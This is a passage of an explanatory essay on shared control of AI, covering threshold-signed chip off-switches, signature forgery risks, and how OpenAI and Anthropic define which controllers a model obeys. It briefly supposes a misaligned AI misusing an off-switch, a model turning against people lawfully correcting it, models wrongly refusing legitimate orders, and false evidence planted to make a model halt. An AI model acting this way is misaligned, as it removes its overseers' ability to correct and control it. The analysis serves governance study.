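An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would permanently disable the chips, while one who stole it could issue unlimited licences. Extra copies help against destruction but give a thief more places to steal it from. Splitting the key into shares helps against both. If any three of five shares are enough to sign, the signers can lose two and keep working, and a thief with two cannot issue licences. Petrie recommends this kind of quorum, along with separate keys for different batches of chips, so that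 one theft does not unlock them all.

### How much of this exists

Secret sharing and threshold signatures are in everyday use, and a quorum of strangers has looked after the root key for more than 15 years. The chips are much less developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, calls hardware controls "largely theoretical". It rates only simpler measures as ready to use, such as cloud companies suspending a customer's account, and customers can avoid those by moving to another country or buying their own chips. Petrie's paper presents a design and does not report a working chip.

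Even if chipmakers adopted the design, the old chips would remain. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would still provide 10% of that computing power after nearly three years, and 1% after five and a half. Only then could a refusal to sign cut computing power by as much as Buterin wants. Designing and manufacturing the first of these chips would add years to that. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what now needs a supercomputer.

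Nobody has settled who would hold the keys. Petrie does not address this, and Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list it as an open research question. They ask whether an international off-switch would need a new institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and how to protect the switch from human hackers and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

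### If someone can forge the signatures

All of these arrangements trust whoever can produce a valid signature. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

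It is unclear how serious this is for shared control. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but that in a joint statement, it and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies' announcement also left open whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the kind of mathematics behind many digital signatures.

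Requiring more signers would hardly help against an attacker who could forge signatures. If all the signers use the same signature method, forging three signatures is little harder than forging one, and the attacker doesn't have to bribe, threaten or otherwise involve any of them. The method is another shared weakness, like the server that five people depend on. Secret sharing would remain secure, since it doesn't depend on a calculation being hard, but an attacker who can forge the final signature doesn't need the shares.

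Petrie's main design is particularly exposed because it uses elliptic-curve signatures and builds the public key permanently into the chip. Fixing the key in place stops an attacker from replacing it, but also stops the owner from repairing a broken signature method with a software update. Petrie anticipated this and proposed mixing several kinds of security block in each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. The blocks without cryptography would check a licence against a long list of secret random digits stored in advance. A forger would have to defeat every kind of block.

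Moving to newer signature methods may not solve the problem. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No working system used HAWK, so the discovery did no harm. But the attack is a good reason to use several unrelated methods for a switch that might have to last ten years.

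The secrecy creates a further problem for any international quorum. Only a few people at two AI companies and in the US government are known to have the details. If one signer knew how to forge the others' signatures, that signer would have sole authority, and the rest might not find out. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. Still, countries asked to trust a shared switch will want to know that the companies and governments it is supposed to restrain can't forge its signatures.

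### When the system has to decide whom to obey

A valid signature shows that someone used the right key, but not that they were willing or entitled to use it. AI developers therefore also train their models to decide whose instructions to follow.

OpenAI shares control through a chain of command, set out in a public document called the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's summary of the October version, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the new version similar to the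 old one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI does not want a model to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Training models to judge instructions that way would also leave OpenAI deciding moral questions for everyone.

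A chain of command works well when two known people disagree. It helps less when someone may have taken over the top position, because the model would first have to determine who is really speaking for OpenAI. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addressed part of the problem of silence by requiring an agent working independently to stop when a shutdown timer ran out, unless someone renewed its permission. This implements Petrie's idea in software, although it relies on the agent to obey.

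Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers illegitimate controllers. Claude normally takes instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that use it and their users, and Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say on safety. But if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained.

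Anthropic gives its model explicit permission to stop obeying, while OpenAI puts more weight on following the chain of command. Anthropic's approach offers some protection if the company is captured, but it gives the model more chances to refuse a legitimate order by mistake.

Letting a system judge whether its controllers are legitimate is a form of predelegation. The developer decides in advance when the system may disregard the people who seem to be in charge. The system then has to recognise those conditions on its own, because the people it would ask are the ones under suspicion. The American nuclear commanders would have had a similar problem in deciding whether the president was really out of reach.

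Under Anthropic's narrow version, Claude may withdraw its help but may not fight back. This allows it to halt, and people can usually reverse a mistaken halt. A model allowed to act against controllers it considered illegitimate would be much more dangerous, since one wrong judgement could turn it against the people lawfully trying to correct it.

Passivity also has drawbacks. Someone who wanted to disable a hospital's AI could feed it false evidence that criminals had taken over the developer. The same trick might fool every copy of a model in the same way, whereas a human commander who fell for it would be only one person making a mistake. Passivity can also help the plotters in a coup, as Davidson warned.

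Changes of control made in good faith may be the hardest cases. If several of Anthropic's founders died, their confidential successors would be strangers giving orders after a disaster, and impostors might look the same. A government order like the one in June 2026 could come through the proper channels and still rest on doubtful law. A model asked to settle such questions would be doing work that takes courts months.

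Developers can reduce how often a model has to judge whether an order is legitimate. A separate program could check signatures before the model sees an order, accept a halt from any one recognised key holder, and require a quorum for a change or release. Developers could register successors' keys in advance, so the program would recognise the successors even if the staff did not. The model's judgement would then matter mostly when the signatures are valid but the order looks as if it was given under threat.
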